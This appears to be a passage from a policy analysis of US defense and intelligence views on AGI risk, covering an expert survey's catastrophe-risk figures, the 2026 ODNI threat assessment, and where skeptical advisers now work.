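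The survey's most alarming result is weaker than it sounds. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. IST had asked how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was and how much risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. On the second question, 35 percent said less than 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to give a figure. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. About 34 of them put the risk at or above their acceptable level, which is 61 percent of the 56 but only 31 percent of all respondents. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, so only about 25 people clearly thought the risk was too high.

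A minority of respondents rejected the whole subject. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Another argued that the military could improve its capabilities without deciding how likely AGI was. Others accused companies of changing the definition of AGI to attract investment. IST doesn't say how many people held these views.

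The skeptics' arguments about adoption had much more support. Respondents thought that shortages of skilled staff, disconnected data and slow purchasing held back military AI more than the technology did. Many called current systems unreliable. Only 10 percent would prioritize AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Many respondents apparently expect AGI in 2032 and still agree with Horowitz about what the Pentagon should do this year.

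### The intelligence agencies' view

US intelligence agencies published their annual list of threats on 18 March, according to Wang (2026) in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*. The list names AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the agencies' statements about AI's dangers support people who doubt the more dramatic warnings. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026) quotes three short passages and says they are all the agencies wrote on the subject. None mentions superintelligence or extinction, and he concludes that the agencies see AI as making existing threats worse. But two of the three are about control. One says "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and the other calls for careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment.

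Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression, calling AI "a major subtheme" of the assessment. The accounts differ partly because Klippenstein looked for dangers from AI itself, while Defense One also counted AI's use in combat and its effect on economic competition.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) doesn't warn about AGI, but this is weak evidence of what the agencies believe, because the assessment says it focuses on threats "primarily during the next year". An analyst who agreed with IST's median respondent that AGI would arrive in 2032 would have had no reason to include it. The assessment also came out before Anthropic announced Mythos, so next year's will be a better test of whether the agencies have changed their minds.

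### Where the skeptics are now

Most of the leading skeptics now advise from outside government. Horowitz, Kahn and Kahl are at universities, and Krishnan and Sacks have left the White House. Alexandr Wang now leads AI development at Meta. Axios reported in April that the company had released its first model under him.

The skeptics' recent advice is mostly about using AI well. Horowitz has kept writing about the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI and, with Kahn, about Ukraine's drones. In June, Elbaum published an article on rivals copying the AI models that give the Pentagon its edge. In the foreword to IST's survey, Shanahan called for independent testing inside and outside government.

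People who think AGI could be close probably have better access to officials on this question than skeptics do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, still advises the government's main AI agency.
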